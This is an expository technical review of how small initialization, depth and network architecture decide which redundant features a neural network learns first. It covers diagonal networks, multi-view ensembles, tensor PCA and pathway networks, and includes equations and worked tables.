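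Alignment makes which mode is learned first depend much less on the random seed. A mode that starts larger by chance gains only a logarithmic head start, as in the two-feature model at $p = 2$. The head start is also small in a wide network, because many hidden units contribute to each mode's starting size.

### How depth stretches the wait

The waiting times of the two-feature model also appear in fully connected linear networks. Jacot and colleagues found that the weights take a time of order $\ln(1/\sigma)$ to leave the origin with two layers, and $\sigma^{-(L-2)}$ with $L > 2$ layers. Deeper networks take longer because the saddle at the origin is flatter. With two layers, the loss curves downward in some directions, but with more layers both the gradient and the curvature are zero at the origin, so only higher-order terms push the weights away.

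Rawal and DeWeese replace total depth with the number of layers that start small. In a chain of single weights, this follows from the growth equation of the two-feature model, with $p$ counting only the small weights. The harder part of their work is to show that the same scaling holds in networks with smooth activation functions, where the layers no longer grow in exact balance.

The waiting time is also proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the label. For a network with one output, Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging label times input, so the features' contributions add as vectors and can cancel. When Rawal and DeWeese turned two equally strong features towards opposite directions, the wait lengthened by about the predicted factor, although neither feature had become weaker. They also tested how the wait depends on Γ and the number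 of small layers, using images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 as inputs. After they fitted a constant factor on one condition, the formula predicted the other waiting times well. The formula does not apply if the contributions cancel completely.

An older result concerns a different question about depth, though it seems to conflict with this one. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers of units on MNIST and found that the number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. However, they held the starting size of the product of all the weight matrices at 0.001. With 99 matrices, this corresponds to about 0.93 per layer, so no single layer started small. If each layer had started at 0.1, the product would have been $10^{-99}$.

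Whether alignment stays silent in deeper networks is an open question. In simulations by Atanasov and colleagues, cited by Martin and colleagues, alignment still came before growth, but the two no longer happened on separate timescales.

### Why an order is not yet a winner

In the day-and-night example, the network eventually learns both modes at every initialization scale σ, because learning the animal mode cannot eliminate the residual error on the day label.

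Stopping early changes this. With σ = 0.001, a network stopped at time 9.5 has learned almost all of the animal mode but only a few per cent of the day mode. Martin and colleagues describe training time as a limit on the number of modes in the network, and this limit is sharp when σ is small. A narrow hidden layer also excludes modes, because each hidden unit can support only one. Saxe and colleagues show that a narrow network with k hidden units keeps the k strongest modes, and that every other resting point is unstable. In the setting of Martin and colleagues, this holds for any σ, so the exclusion comes from the width rather than from small weights.

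σ can change the final solution only if several solutions fit the training data. Jacot and colleagues created such a case by training networks to complete a 30 × 30 matrix from 20% of its entries. Many matrices agree with the known entries, but the true one had only a single mode. Networks that started from large weights found solutions with nearly the full number of modes, and their error on the hidden entries was about as high as if they had predicted zero everywhere, or higher. With small starting weights, the error came close to zero. Once one mode has fitted all the known entries, there is no residual left to make the other modes grow, so they stay near their starting size.

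However, a network biased toward learning few modes can still use several features. In the original cow photograph example, the network has one output, so the correlation matrix is a single row, (1, 0.8), with only one mode. A fully connected linear network that starts with small weights learns both features together as this one mode and ends with the same coefficients as in the lazy regime, 0.61 and 0.49.

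*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which incremental learning leads to solutions with few modes in fully connected linear networks and few nonzero coordinates in diagonal ones. Redundant features compete in the diagonal network because each has its own weights.

### From the sum of squares to the sum of absolute values

In the two-layer diagonal network of Woodworth and colleagues (2020), the coefficient of feature $i$ is $\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and all the weights start at σ. Let $G_i$ be the correlation between feature $i$ and the residual, added up over training time. Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies $u_i$ by $e^{2G_i}$ and $v_i$ by $e^{-2G_i}$, which gives

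$$\beta_i = 2\sigma^2 \sinh(4G_i).$$

Each training example contributes to $G_i$ the value of feature $i$ on that example, times the example's accumulated residual. The accumulated residuals are the same for all features, so they play the role of Lagrange multipliers, one for each example that the network has to fit. The equation above is then the condition for a constrained minimum. If training reaches zero error, it ends at the perfect fit that minimizes

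$$Q_\sigma(\beta) = \sum_i \int_0^{\beta_i} \operatorname{arcsinh}\!\Bigl(\frac{b}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr)\,db.$$

The integrand is the rate at which $Q_\sigma$ increases as a coefficient grows. For large σ, this rate is close to $b/2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to the coefficient, so $Q_\sigma$ becomes the sum of squares divided by $4\sigma^2$. For small σ and a positive coefficient, the rate is close to $2\ln(1/\sigma) + \ln b$. The first term dominates as σ goes to zero, so the rate barely depends on the coefficient's size, and $Q_\sigma$ approaches a constant times the sum of absolute values.

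Suppose two features have strengths $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.9$, and the only constraint is $\beta_1 + 0.9\beta_2 = 1$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares has coefficients of 0.55 and 0.50, so the features supply 55% and 45% of the output. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values uses only the first feature, because each unit of its coefficient produces more output. The table shows the solutions between these limits and the corresponding solutions for three layers, where each coefficient is a difference of two cubed weights.

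| σ | Stronger feature's share, two layers | Excess of the sum of absolute values over its minimum, two layers | Stronger feature's share, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 5.0% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 4.1% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 3.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 81% | 2.1% | over 99.999% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 95% | 0.6% | practically 100% |

The marginal penalty, which is the added penalty per unit increase in a coefficient, explains why selection is so slow with two layers. At σ = 0.001, it is 13.8 at a coefficient of 1 and 11.5 at a coefficient of 0.1. The weaker feature produces 10% less output per unit of coefficient, but its marginal penalty is 17% lower when its coefficient is 0.1 and the stronger feature's is 1, so the network uses some of it. With three layers, the marginal penalty at 0.1 is only about 0.1% lower than at 1, so the network hardly uses the weaker feature.

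The marginal penalty also explains why two-layer networks need an exponentially small σ to approach the second limit, while a polynomially small σ is enough for deeper ones. It differs from a constant by a fraction of order 1/ln(1/σ) with two layers, and of order $\sigma^{p-2}$ with $p \ge 3$ layers.

Woodworth and colleagues' two-layer bound is on the sum of absolute values. When the features are nearly equal, this sum is a weak test of whether the network has selected one of them. In the example, even the lazy solution exceeds the minimum by only 5%. At σ = 0.001 the excess is 2%, but the weaker feature still supplies almost a fifth of the output.

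The same logarithm sets the threshold in the two-feature model. If the weaker feature's weights start ρ times larger, its penalty at small σ, which is about 2 ln(1/σ), falls by 2 ln ρ. With three or more layers, starting ρ times larger divides the penalty by $\rho^{p-2}$, so the small-σ limit is a weighted sum of absolute values whose coefficients depend on the random initialization.

### The order in which coordinates switch on

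$Q_\sigma$ determines where training ends but not the path it takes. Rawal and DeWeese credit Berthier (2023) and Pesme and Flammarion (2023) with the result that, as σ goes to zero, a diagonal network activates its coordinates one after another, moving from saddle to saddle. The growth equation gives $u_i = \sigma e^{2G_i}$, so a feature switches on when its accumulated correlation $G_i$ reaches ln(1/σ)/2, and the features that reach this threshold first are learned first. The active features then adjust to the best fit they can reach, almost instantly on this timescale, and from then on the inactive features accumulate only their correlation with the residual.

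When the background and the shape both predict every label, the background switches on at time 1, in units of ln(1/σ)/2. By then the shape has accumulated 0.8 of what it needs to switch on. Once the background fits the labels, the residual vanishes, so the shape stays at 0.8 for the rest of training. Its weight has grown from σ to $\sigma^{0.2}$, or in general to $\sigma^{\delta}$, so it still supplies about 5% of the output at σ = 0.001.

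In the earlier variant where 5% of the photographs break the link between animal and background, the background switches on at time 1.11. By then the shape has accumulated 0.89. It continues at the reduced rate of 0.15 and switches on at time 1.84, and the background's coefficient returns to zero in the same step. A learned feature can therefore drop out, so the number of active features need not increase at every saddle. If training stops between times 1.11 and 1.84, the network relies almost entirely on the background.

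## Random starts in high dimension: image classes and hidden signals

A fully connected linear network initialized with small weights combines redundant features into a single mode, so they never compete. A nonlinear network can select one of two redundant features even when every neuron has access to both, because a neuron's response to a feature controls how fast it learns that feature. A feature's head start is then its alignment with the closest of many random initial weight vectors, rather than the size of one weight.

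### Two sufficient features per image class

Averaging the outputs of a group of networks, called an ensemble, usually improves test accuracy, even when the networks differ only in their random seeds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that this works because networks with different seeds learn different features.

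Most photographs of cars show both wheels and headlights, but a few show only one of the two, and either is enough to recognize a car. The simplest version of Allen-Zhu and Li's data model has two classes with two features each. In 80% of the examples, called multi-view examples, both features of the correct class appear at full size. The other 20% are single-view examples, half with only the first feature and half with only the second. Every example also contains a faint trace of one feature from the wrong class.

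The full model has $k$ classes, and each image consists of many patches. A feature occupies a few patches, and the rest contain noise. The network has $m$ neurons for each class. Each neuron applies the same weights to every patch and adds up its responses. For a negative input $x$ the response is zero, and for a positive one it is

$$\frac{x^q}{q\,\varrho^{\,q-1}}\ \text{ if } x\le\varrho, \qquad x-\Bigl(1-\frac1q\Bigr)\varrho\ \text{ if } x\ge\varrho .$$

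This activation function is a ReLU with a smoothed corner. Its output is a power of the input, with exponent $q$ at least 3, when the input is below the small threshold ϱ, and a straight line when the input is above it.

The power produces the competition. Let $a$ be a neuron's alignment with the wheel feature, meaning the inner product of its weights with the direction of that feature, and let $z$ be the size of the wheel in a patch. The neuron's input from that patch is about $az$. While this is small, the neuron adds an amount proportional to $a^q z^q$ to the output for "car". Early in training, gradient descent therefore changes the alignment at a rate proportional to

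$$S\,a^{q-1}\,r .$$

Here $r$ is the residual, one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class. $S$ is the sum of $z^q$ over the wheel patches of a car photograph, averaged over the multi-view training examples, with photographs of other classes counting as zero. This is the growth equation of the two-feature model, with growth order $p = q$ and $S$ in place of the strength $s$. The best-aligned neuron grows fastest, and its lead widens as it grows.

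This argument depends on the features lying in separate patches, which gives each alignment its own growth rate even though both belong to the same weight vector. If a neuron received both features in one combined input, its response would depend on $a_1z_1 + a_2z_2$, and the gradients along the two features would share the factor $(a_1z_1 + a_2z_2)^{q-1}$. The alignments would grow together in the ratio $z_1$ to $z_2$, regardless of which started larger. Rawal and DeWeese found this joint growth in fully connected networks.

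Once the network has learned one feature of a class, it classifies all the multi-view examples of that class correctly by a wide margin. Their residual almost vanishes, and the other feature's alignment stays near its starting size. The remaining examples are the single-view ones that lack the learned feature. In the simplest version they make up 10% of the training set, which is too few to make the second feature grow. The network instead memorizes them through the random noise in their patches, which differs from image to image. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training set and about 90% on new images.

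Here the network can reduce its error by memorizing examples, which the two-feature model could not do. In the cow photographs with 5% exceptions, the leftover error could shrink only if the shape's weights grew. Memorization removes that error without any further feature learning, so the feature that dominates first stays dominant.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a large number of classes. If a small fraction μ of all examples are single-view, a trained network's test error lies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ with high probability. Networks that learn different features can all fall in this narrow range because single-view examples lack each of the two features equally often. A network that learns to detect wheels and one that learns to detect headlights make about the same number of mistakes, but on different photographs.

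### The condition for winning

The appendix states exactly which feature wins. For a given class, let $\Lambda_1$ be the largest starting alignment of any of its $m$ neurons with feature 1, and $\Lambda_2$ the largest with feature 2. Feature 1 belongs to a set called $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$\Lambda_1 \;\ge\; \Lambda_2\left(\frac{S_2}{S_1}\right)^{\frac{1}{q-2}}\left(1+\frac{1}{\log^2 m}\right).$$

If feature 1 is in $\mathcal{M}$, the network learns it and does not learn feature 2. The last factor is a margin that excludes near ties. Without it, and with $\rho = \Lambda_2/\Lambda_1$ as the starting ratio, the condition becomes

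$$\frac{S_1}{S_2} \ge \rho^{\,q-2},$$

which is the threshold of the two-feature model for $p \ge 3$. Multiplying all the starting weights by a constant changes $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ by the same factor, so σ cancels. The margin depends only on the number of neurons.

The cancellation holds only while the alignments start below ϱ. With a larger σ, many neurons start on the linear part of the activation, where a feature's growth rate no longer depends on its alignment. This corresponds to growth order 1 in the two-feature model, so the features share the output. The theorem does not cover that case. It sets σ according to the number of classes through $\sigma^{q-2} = 1/k$, which gives σ = 0.1 for $q = 4$ and 100 classes, and it requires the stray feature noise in each patch to be small compared with σ. It therefore does not describe what happens when σ varies for a fixed data set.

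$S$ depends steeply on how large a feature appears in the image. For $q = 4$, if the wheel has size 1 in one patch and the headlight has size 0.8 in another, the headlight's $S$ is only 0.41 times the wheel's, and the headlight needs a starting alignment 1.56 times as large to win. $S$ also depends on how concentrated a feature is. A feature of size 1 in a single patch has eight times the $S$ of a feature spread over two patches at size 0.5 each, so in such a network a compact feature has a large advantage over a diffuse one with the same total signal.

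### How often the weaker feature wins

Allen-Zhu and Li show that one of the two features is in $\mathcal{M}$ with probability approaching 1. They also show that the weaker feature, the one with the smaller $S$, wins with probability at least some fixed power of $1/m$, which they describe as non-negligible.

Its size depends on the number of neurons, since the largest of many random alignments varies less than a single one. The table gives the odds for $q = 4$, calculated from the condition above without the margin. The first row repeats the single-draw case from the two-feature model.

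| Neurons per class | Weaker feature wins if 90% as strong | Weaker feature wins if half as strong | Advantage needed to win from 95% of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 39% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 41% | 7% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 31% | 0.1% | 0.30 |

More neurons therefore lower the advantage needed for a deterministic win, but a smaller σ cannot lower it at this growth order. The improvement is slow because it depends on the logarithm of the number of neurons, much as the improvement at $p = 2$ depended on the logarithm of 1/σ. Even with 10,000 neurons per class, a feature that is 10% weaker wins almost a third of the time.

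The same odds determine how many networks an ensemble needs. If the two features of a class are equally strong, ten networks all learn the same one in only 0.2% of classes. If networks learn the weaker feature 7% of the time, all ten miss it in about half of the classes. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble theorem, which assumes that the number of neurons per class grows only as a power of log $k$. Under that assumption, a similarly small number of networks is enough to cover both features of every class and remove almost all of the test error.

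### Ensembles as indirect evidence

In experiments from 2020, Allen-Zhu and Li compared ordinary image networks with kernel models built from the linear approximation of a network at its random start. They trained ten copies of each model from different seeds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the copies' outputs. They also trained the sum of several copies as one large model. Finally, they used distillation, in which a single model learns to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities instead of the labels.

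| Model | Single | Ensemble of ten | Copies trained as one sum | Single, distilled from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% |
| ResNet-28-10 (five times wider) | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (four copies) | 83.81% |
| Kernel model ResNet10-4-NTK′ | 31.90% (best of ten) | 38.32% | 41.47% | 31.38% |

The ensemble also helped the kernel model, by more than six points, so a gain from averaging doesn't by itself show that seeds select different features. The results of training the sum (fourth column) are more informative. For the kernel model, this worked better than averaging separately trained copies, because each copy has its own fixed set of random features and training the sum finds the best combination of all of them. For the ordinary networks, training the sum gave little or no improvement over a single network, and ResNet-28-2 lost three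 points.

This pattern would arise if a shared residual determined which features the copies learn. When the copies are trained as a sum, they all fit the same residual. Once the best-aligned neuron in any copy has learned wheels, the residual on most car photographs vanishes for every copy, and headlights stay unlearned. Copies trained separately each have their own residual, so one can learn wheels and another headlights.

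Distillation results support the same conclusion. Suppose part of a cat photograph slightly resembles a headlight. An ensemble that has learned to detect headlights gives "car" a small probability, and a network trained to match that probability has to learn to detect headlights too. Distillation raised the accuracy of ResNet-28-2 by almost three points but did not help the kernel model. Allen-Zhu and Li then averaged ten distilled networks, which gained only 1.4 points over a single distilled network, compared with 4.8 for the original ten. The smaller gain would be expected if each distilled network already had most of the features.

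This evidence is indirect. Accuracy does not identify which features a network uses, and the experiments do not vary σ. The kernel model differs from the ResNets in architecture, optimizer and image preprocessing as well as training regime, and it is less than half as accurate. The summed network's low score may simply reflect a much smaller effective learning rate, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained the average of the ten copies with the same settings as a single network, and averaging divides each copy's gradient by ten. The theory also predicts that an ensemble removes nearly all of the error, whereas the ensemble of ResNet-28-2 networks removed about a fifth of it.

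Two further experiments examine the features more directly. Heat maps for a few car photographs show ten ResNet-34 networks relying on different parts of the car. In the other experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took the output of an intermediate layer of ResNet-28-2, divided its channels into eight groups and trained a new network on each group. Mean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the accuracy of the eight-network ensemble fell by only 1.4 points, to 78.2%. This is good evidence that different parts of the representation each suffice for many images, although the experimenters chose which part each network received instead of leaving it to the random seeds.

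They also looked for data on which ensembles fail. When the inputs were Gaussian noise or a mixture of Gaussians, and another network supplied the labels, averaging ten networks gave almost no improvement. Different seeds alone therefore don't make averaging help, because the benefit also depends on the structure of the data. This result doesn't show that redundant features are the structure that matters, since photographs differ from Gaussian noise in many other ways.

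### Later tests of the multi-view account

Later work gives stronger evidence that redundant features exist than that the seed selects among them. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) studies a method for training with few labels and interprets its results as confirming that each class has several independent features. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) looks for small parts of an image that are sufficient for a given network's prediction. Although the method analyzed each image separately, images that the network classified as cats tended to share such parts, for instance the eyes. The paper says this only suggests a link to the multi-view model, because each of its views belongs to a single image and network, not to a class.

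*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022), which studies training on equal blends of two examples, proves essentially the same result about starting alignments. After adjustment for the data, one feature of each class starts ahead by a clear margin, and it then grows much faster than the other. The proof uses Allen-Zhu and Li's techniques, so it is more an extension of their argument than an independent test of it.

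A more serious challenge is to the inference that ensembles improve performance because their members learn different features. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Encouraging the members to disagree improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, and discouraging disagreement among large networks often did no harm. If ensembles benefited from variety among their members, reducing that variety should usually hurt performance. However, the study measured variety in predictions, and two networks that rely on different features agree on every multi-view example. The results therefore weaken the inference but do not rule out that ensembles benefit from members learning different features.

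The review *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) leaves the question open. It credits Zhang and Bottou (2023) with observing that an ensemble of small networks clearly outperforms one larger network on data unlike the training set, although the two perform similarly on ordinary test data. The review concludes that a single network misses features during training. But it also cites work that attributes ensembles' performance on unfamiliar data mainly to how well they do on familiar data.

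### Hidden directions in a noisy tensor

A statistical problem allows much more precise results about which signal is recovered. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*, study the recovery of several unknown directions from noisy data. They treat this problem, which does not involve a neural network, as a benchmark for learning functions that depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. Networks learn such functions better than kernel methods do.

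A tensor of order $p$ is an array of numbers with $p$ indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. Each observation is a tensor of order $p$, with $N$ positions along each index, and consists of random noise plus $r$ signals. Signal $i$ is the $p$-fold product of a hidden unit vector $v_i$ with itself, multiplied by a strength $\lambda_i$. The hidden vectors are perpendicular to one another. The algorithm adjusts $r$ estimates $x_1,\dots,x_r$, keeping them perpendicular to one another and at length 1, and uses a fresh observation for every step. The quantities to track are the correlations $m_{ij} = \langle v_i, x_j\rangle$ between signal $i$ and estimate $j$.

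There is no initialization scale σ in this problem, because every estimate has length 1 throughout. The dimension sets the size of the starting correlations instead. A random unit vector in $N$ dimensions has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt N$ with any fixed direction, so

$$m_{ij}(0) = \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sqrt N},$$

where the $\gamma_{ij}$ are approximately independent standard Gaussian numbers. Making the starting correlations ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many dimensions.

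While all correlations are small, each grows at a rate proportional to

$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\, m_{ij}^{\,p-1},$$

because the loss gives estimate $j$ the weight $\lambda_j$. This is again the growth equation of the two-feature model. The tensor order is the growth order, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ plays the part of the strength, and $1/\sqrt N$ replaces σ.

For $p \ge 3$, the correlation with the largest value of $\lambda_i\lambda_j\gamma_{ij}^{p-2}$ becomes large first. The rest of the outcome follows from what Ben Arous and colleagues call greedy maximum selection. This procedure puts the values in a table with one row for each signal and one column for each estimate. It selects the largest entry, deletes that entry's row and column, and repeats until no entries remain. Each selected entry pairs a signal with the estimate that recovers it.

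Suppose $p = 3$, the strengths are 3 and 1, and the starting draws are $\gamma_{11} = 0.2$, $\gamma_{12} = 1.1$, $\gamma_{21} = 0.9$ and $\gamma_{22} = 0.5$. The table is then

| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 (strength 3) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Signal 2 (strength 1) | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The largest entry is 3.3, so estimate 2 recovers the strong signal and estimate 1 is left with the weak one. The algorithm finds both signals, but in swapped positions, because estimate 1 happened to start almost perpendicular to the strong signal.

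Deleting rows and columns corresponds to a process in training that Ben Arous and colleagues call sequential elimination. When one estimate turns toward a signal, the constraint keeps the other estimates perpendicular to that estimate, so their correlations with the signal shrink. The first estimate's correlations with the other signals shrink too, since a unit vector cannot align closely with two perpendicular directions. For $p = 3$, the shrinking starts when the leading correlation reaches order $N^{-1/6}$, well before it is close to 1. A correlation that involves neither that signal nor that estimate falls by at most order $\log N/N$, which is negligible compared with its size of $1/\sqrt N$, and it then grows in turn.

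The signals all contribute separately to the data, and the algorithm recovers every one of them, unlike in the car photographs, where the losing feature stayed unlearned because the winner had removed the residual. The signals compete only for estimates, so a random start affects the order in which they are learned and which estimate matches which signal, but not which signals the algorithm eventually finds.

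### How far apart the signals must be

For order 3 and above, Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, from positive starting correlations, the algorithm recovers all the signals in the pairing given by greedy maximum selection, whatever their strengths. It needs somewhat more than $N^{p-2}$ observations. For estimate 1 to recover signal 1, estimate 2 to recover signal 2 and so on, the strengths must be far apart. The theorem guarantees this for each signal with probability at least $1 - 1/\eta$ if every strength exceeds the next by a factor of at least

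$$\left(\frac{24}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\eta\sqrt{\log\eta}\right)^{p-2}.$$

For a probability of 95%, η is 20, and the factor is about 330 at order 3 and about 110,000 at order 4. These factors are sufficient but larger than necessary. With two signals, the probability can be calculated directly from the Gaussian draws in the table of starting values, and a factor of about 18 is enough at order 3 and about 320 at order 4. A factor of 18 corresponds to a predictive advantage of δ = 0.94, close to the 0.92 that the two-feature model required at $p = 3$. Neither version of the condition depends on the dimension, just as the earlier threshold did not depend on σ.

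At order 2 the requirement is much weaker. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that if each strength exceeds the next by any fixed percentage, the probability of the correct pairing approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The random draws now enter through a logarithm. A correlation becomes large after a time proportional to

$$\frac{\ln(\sqrt N/\gamma_{ij})}{\lambda_i\lambda_j}.$$

With the draws from the example above and $N = 500$, estimate 1 reaches the strong signal at time 0.52 in these units, while estimate 2 would not reach it until 1.00. The same start that led to a swap at order 3 therefore gives the correct pairing at order 2.

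A simulation in the paper shows the same contrast with three signals of strengths 3, 2 and 1 in 500 dimensions. At order 2, with 230 observations, each estimate recovered its own signal. At order 3, with 3,200 observations, the estimates again recovered all three signals, but the pairing was different. These are single runs, so they illustrate the theorems but don't show how often each outcome occurs.

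"Any fixed percentage" is a statement about the limit of infinite dimension. For a finite $N$, substituting $1/\sqrt N$ for σ in the two-feature threshold at $p = 2$ gives

$$\delta > \frac{2\ln\rho}{\ln N}.$$

If the competing correlation starts twice as large, the strong signal needs an advantage of about 0.22 in 500 dimensions, 0.10 in a million and 0.05 in a trillion. Squaring the dimension halves the required advantage. Ben Arous and colleagues likewise point out that signals of similar strength are sensitive to finite dimension.

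At order 2, competitors also grow before they are eliminated. By the time the leading correlation becomes large, they have grown from $N^{-1/2}$ to about $N^{-\delta/2}$, where δ is the relative gap between the two signal strengths. This matches the growth from σ to $\sigma^\delta$ in the two-feature model. The competitors begin to shrink only when the leading correlation reaches about $\sqrt{\lambda_2/\lambda_1}$, or 0.71 if the leading signal is twice as strong as the other. At order 3 and above, they are still close to their starting size when the leading correlation becomes large.

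When the signals are equally strong, each estimate at order 3 and above still settles on a single signal, and the random start determines which one. At order 2, rotating the estimates among themselves does not change the loss, so nothing favors a single signal. The algorithm finds the subspace that the signals span, but each estimate is generally a mixture of several signals. The same contrast appears in the two-feature model when its features are equally strong.

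At order 2, Ben Arous and colleagues leave open the case between these two results, where the gap between the strengths shrinks as the dimension grows. The finite-dimensional threshold suggests that a gap much larger than $1/\ln N$ would still determine the pairing from nearly every start, while a much smaller gap would behave like a tie.

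## Pathway networks: shared and separate solutions in competition

In the cases so far, the competitor with the stronger signal in the data was faster. In a network that performs many tasks, weights that serve several tasks can also outgrow weights that serve only one, because they receive a training signal from every task they serve. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) works out the consequences for a network that has to connect many inputs to many outputs.

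### One task, several solutions

The task resembles translation between M languages. The network receives an item in one of M input domains and has to give the matching answer in one of M output domains. There are M² possible routes, all with the same underlying mapping. In the main simulations, the mapping assigns seven properties to each of four items.

Each input domain has its own weight matrix into the hidden layers, and each output domain has its own matrix out of them. Another matrix connects the two hidden layers. Gates switch on the input and output matrices for the current route and switch off the others. The network is linear when the gates are fixed, but switching them lets it compute nonlinear functions.

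In one solution, all the input matrices map to the same hidden representation, and all the output matrices read from it. In another, each input domain, or even each route, has its own representation. The gates allow sharing but do not enforce it. In a simulation with ten input domains and 64 hidden units, each domain needed at most four hidden directions, one per item, so the hidden layer had room for ten separate representations.

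Both solutions can reach zero training error, but they differ on routes that the training set leaves out. For example, the training set might contain Finnish to Spanish and German to Thai, but not Finnish to Thai. A network with a common code can translate from Finnish to Thai without further training, while one with separate codes cannot, because its Thai output weights were never trained on the Finnish code.

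### Pathway counting

Suppose first that training covers all M² routes equally often. Let $P$ be the number of routes that use one hidden path, so that $P = 1$ if every route has its own path and $P = M^2$ if all routes share one. Let $a$ be the size of a mode in the input matrix and in the output matrix, which start equal, and let $b$ be its size in the hidden matrix. For a mode of strength $s$ and inputs of unit variance, the equations of Saxe and colleagues become

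$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,ab\,(s-a^2b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,a^2\,(s-a^2b).$$

The term in parentheses is the residual, and the fraction in front is the share of training examples that reach each matrix. A hidden path with $P$ routes connects $\sqrt P$ inputs to $\sqrt P$ outputs. Its hidden matrix therefore learns from $P/M^2$ of the examples, and each of its input and output matrices learns from $\sqrt P/M^2$. A matrix learns faster when more routes pass through it, which is the idea of pathway counting. The growth of $b$ also speeds up the growth of $a$, and vice versa.

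While the output is small, the residual stays close to $s$, and the equations have a simple solution. If all the weights start at σ, a path with $P > 1$ takes off at

$$T = \frac{M^2}{s\sigma}\cdot\frac{\arctan\sqrt{c-1}}{c\,\sqrt{c-1}}, \qquad c=\sqrt P.$$

For $P = 1$, the second fraction is 1. The table compares the resulting times for ten input and ten output domains. The last column uses the odds from the two-feature model at growth order 3, because three weights lie between input and output. This calculation assumes that a single Gaussian draw sets the starting size of all the weights in a path.

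| Routes through one hidden path | How many times sooner it takes off than a dedicated path | Equivalent predictive advantage δ | Loses to a dedicated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 (groups of two) | 2.5 | 0.61 | 24% |
| 25 (groups of five) | 9 | 0.89 | 7% |
| 100 (full sharing) | 24 | 0.96 | 3% |

The two-feature model required δ = 0.92 for a win from 95% of starts. Full sharing gives a larger δ, even though every path has the same data and target. The 95% figure is only a rough guide here, because the paths in a real network are matrices, whose starting sizes vary less than single draws, and the shared path competes with many dedicated paths instead of one.

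The paths that lose the competition hardly develop. By the time the fully shared path starts to grow rapidly, a dedicated path of the same starting size has grown by only about 4%. The shared path then fits the labels on every route, which leaves no residual error for the other paths to fit.

Saxe and colleagues checked the equations against a simulated network with seven input and seven output domains. They trained each input with four of the outputs, starting from small random weights. The theory predicts that the hidden matrix grows $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.6, times as much as the input and output matrices, and the simulation agreed well, particularly for the stronger modes. The trained network gave the correct outputs on all the routes left out of training.

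### Sharing disappears at large initialization scales

As at growth order 3 in the two-feature model, σ affects whether the paths have time to compete, but not which path takes off first. Saxe and colleagues varied the initialization scale, measured by the singular values of the starting matrices, and trained each network on the same subset of routes.

All the networks reached zero training error. The loss fell in steps at small scales and smoothly at large ones. Only the networks with small initial weights worked on the untrained routes. In those networks, an item produced similar activity in the first hidden layer whichever domain it came from. As the scale grew, the representations became separate, and at the largest scales each domain kept its own random code.

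The tangent kernel explains why large initial weights prevent transfer. Training on one route changes the output on another only if the kernel between them is nonzero. Finnish to Thai shares an input matrix with Finnish to Spanish, but the random output matrices for Thai and Spanish respond to nearly perpendicular hidden directions. It shares an output matrix with German to Thai, but the random input matrices for Finnish and German produce nearly perpendicular activity. All three routes use the same hidden matrix, but its contribution to the kernel is proportional to the product of the input and output overlaps, so it is small too. In a wide lazy network, the output for Finnish to Thai therefore stays close to its random initial value, however well the network learns the other two routes.

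Winner-take-all selection helps in this task because the solution the network learns fastest also generalizes. It hurts generalization when the fastest-learned feature is misleading. For example, a network that relies on grass to recognize cows can fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

### How many routes the training set must cover

A small initialization does not reliably lead to the shared solution if training covers too few routes. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with ten input and ten output domains and varied $K$, the number of outputs trained with each input. When $K$ was small, the error on the untrained routes was large. The network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes.

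The shared path's lead grows with $K$ because its matrices learn from more routes. Each input matrix on the shared path learns from $K$ routes and the hidden matrix from all $KM$, while a dedicated path learns from one. Repeating the earlier calculation with $M = 10$ shows that the shared path takes off about $2.4K$ times sooner than a dedicated one, which is 2.4 times sooner with one output per input and 9.6 times sooner with four.

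To test this on images, Saxe and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 and MNIST into routing tasks. Each input domain had its own transformation of the images, and each output domain had its own reordering of the ten class labels. They used 40 rotations and 40 reorderings for CIFAR-10, giving 1,600 routes, and 100 fixed pixel scramblings and 100 reorderings for MNIST, giving 10,000. On both data sets, accuracy on the trained routes was always high, and accuracy on the untrained routes matched it when training covered about 40% of all routes.

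The MNIST test is more demanding than the CIFAR-10 test because scrambled digits have no visible resemblance across domains, so each input matrix has to learn its own mapping into the common representation. In the CIFAR-10 test, neighboring rotations differ by only 4.5 degrees, and the images first passed through part of a ResNet18 already trained to classify CIFAR-10. That test therefore concerns routing more than learning visual features.

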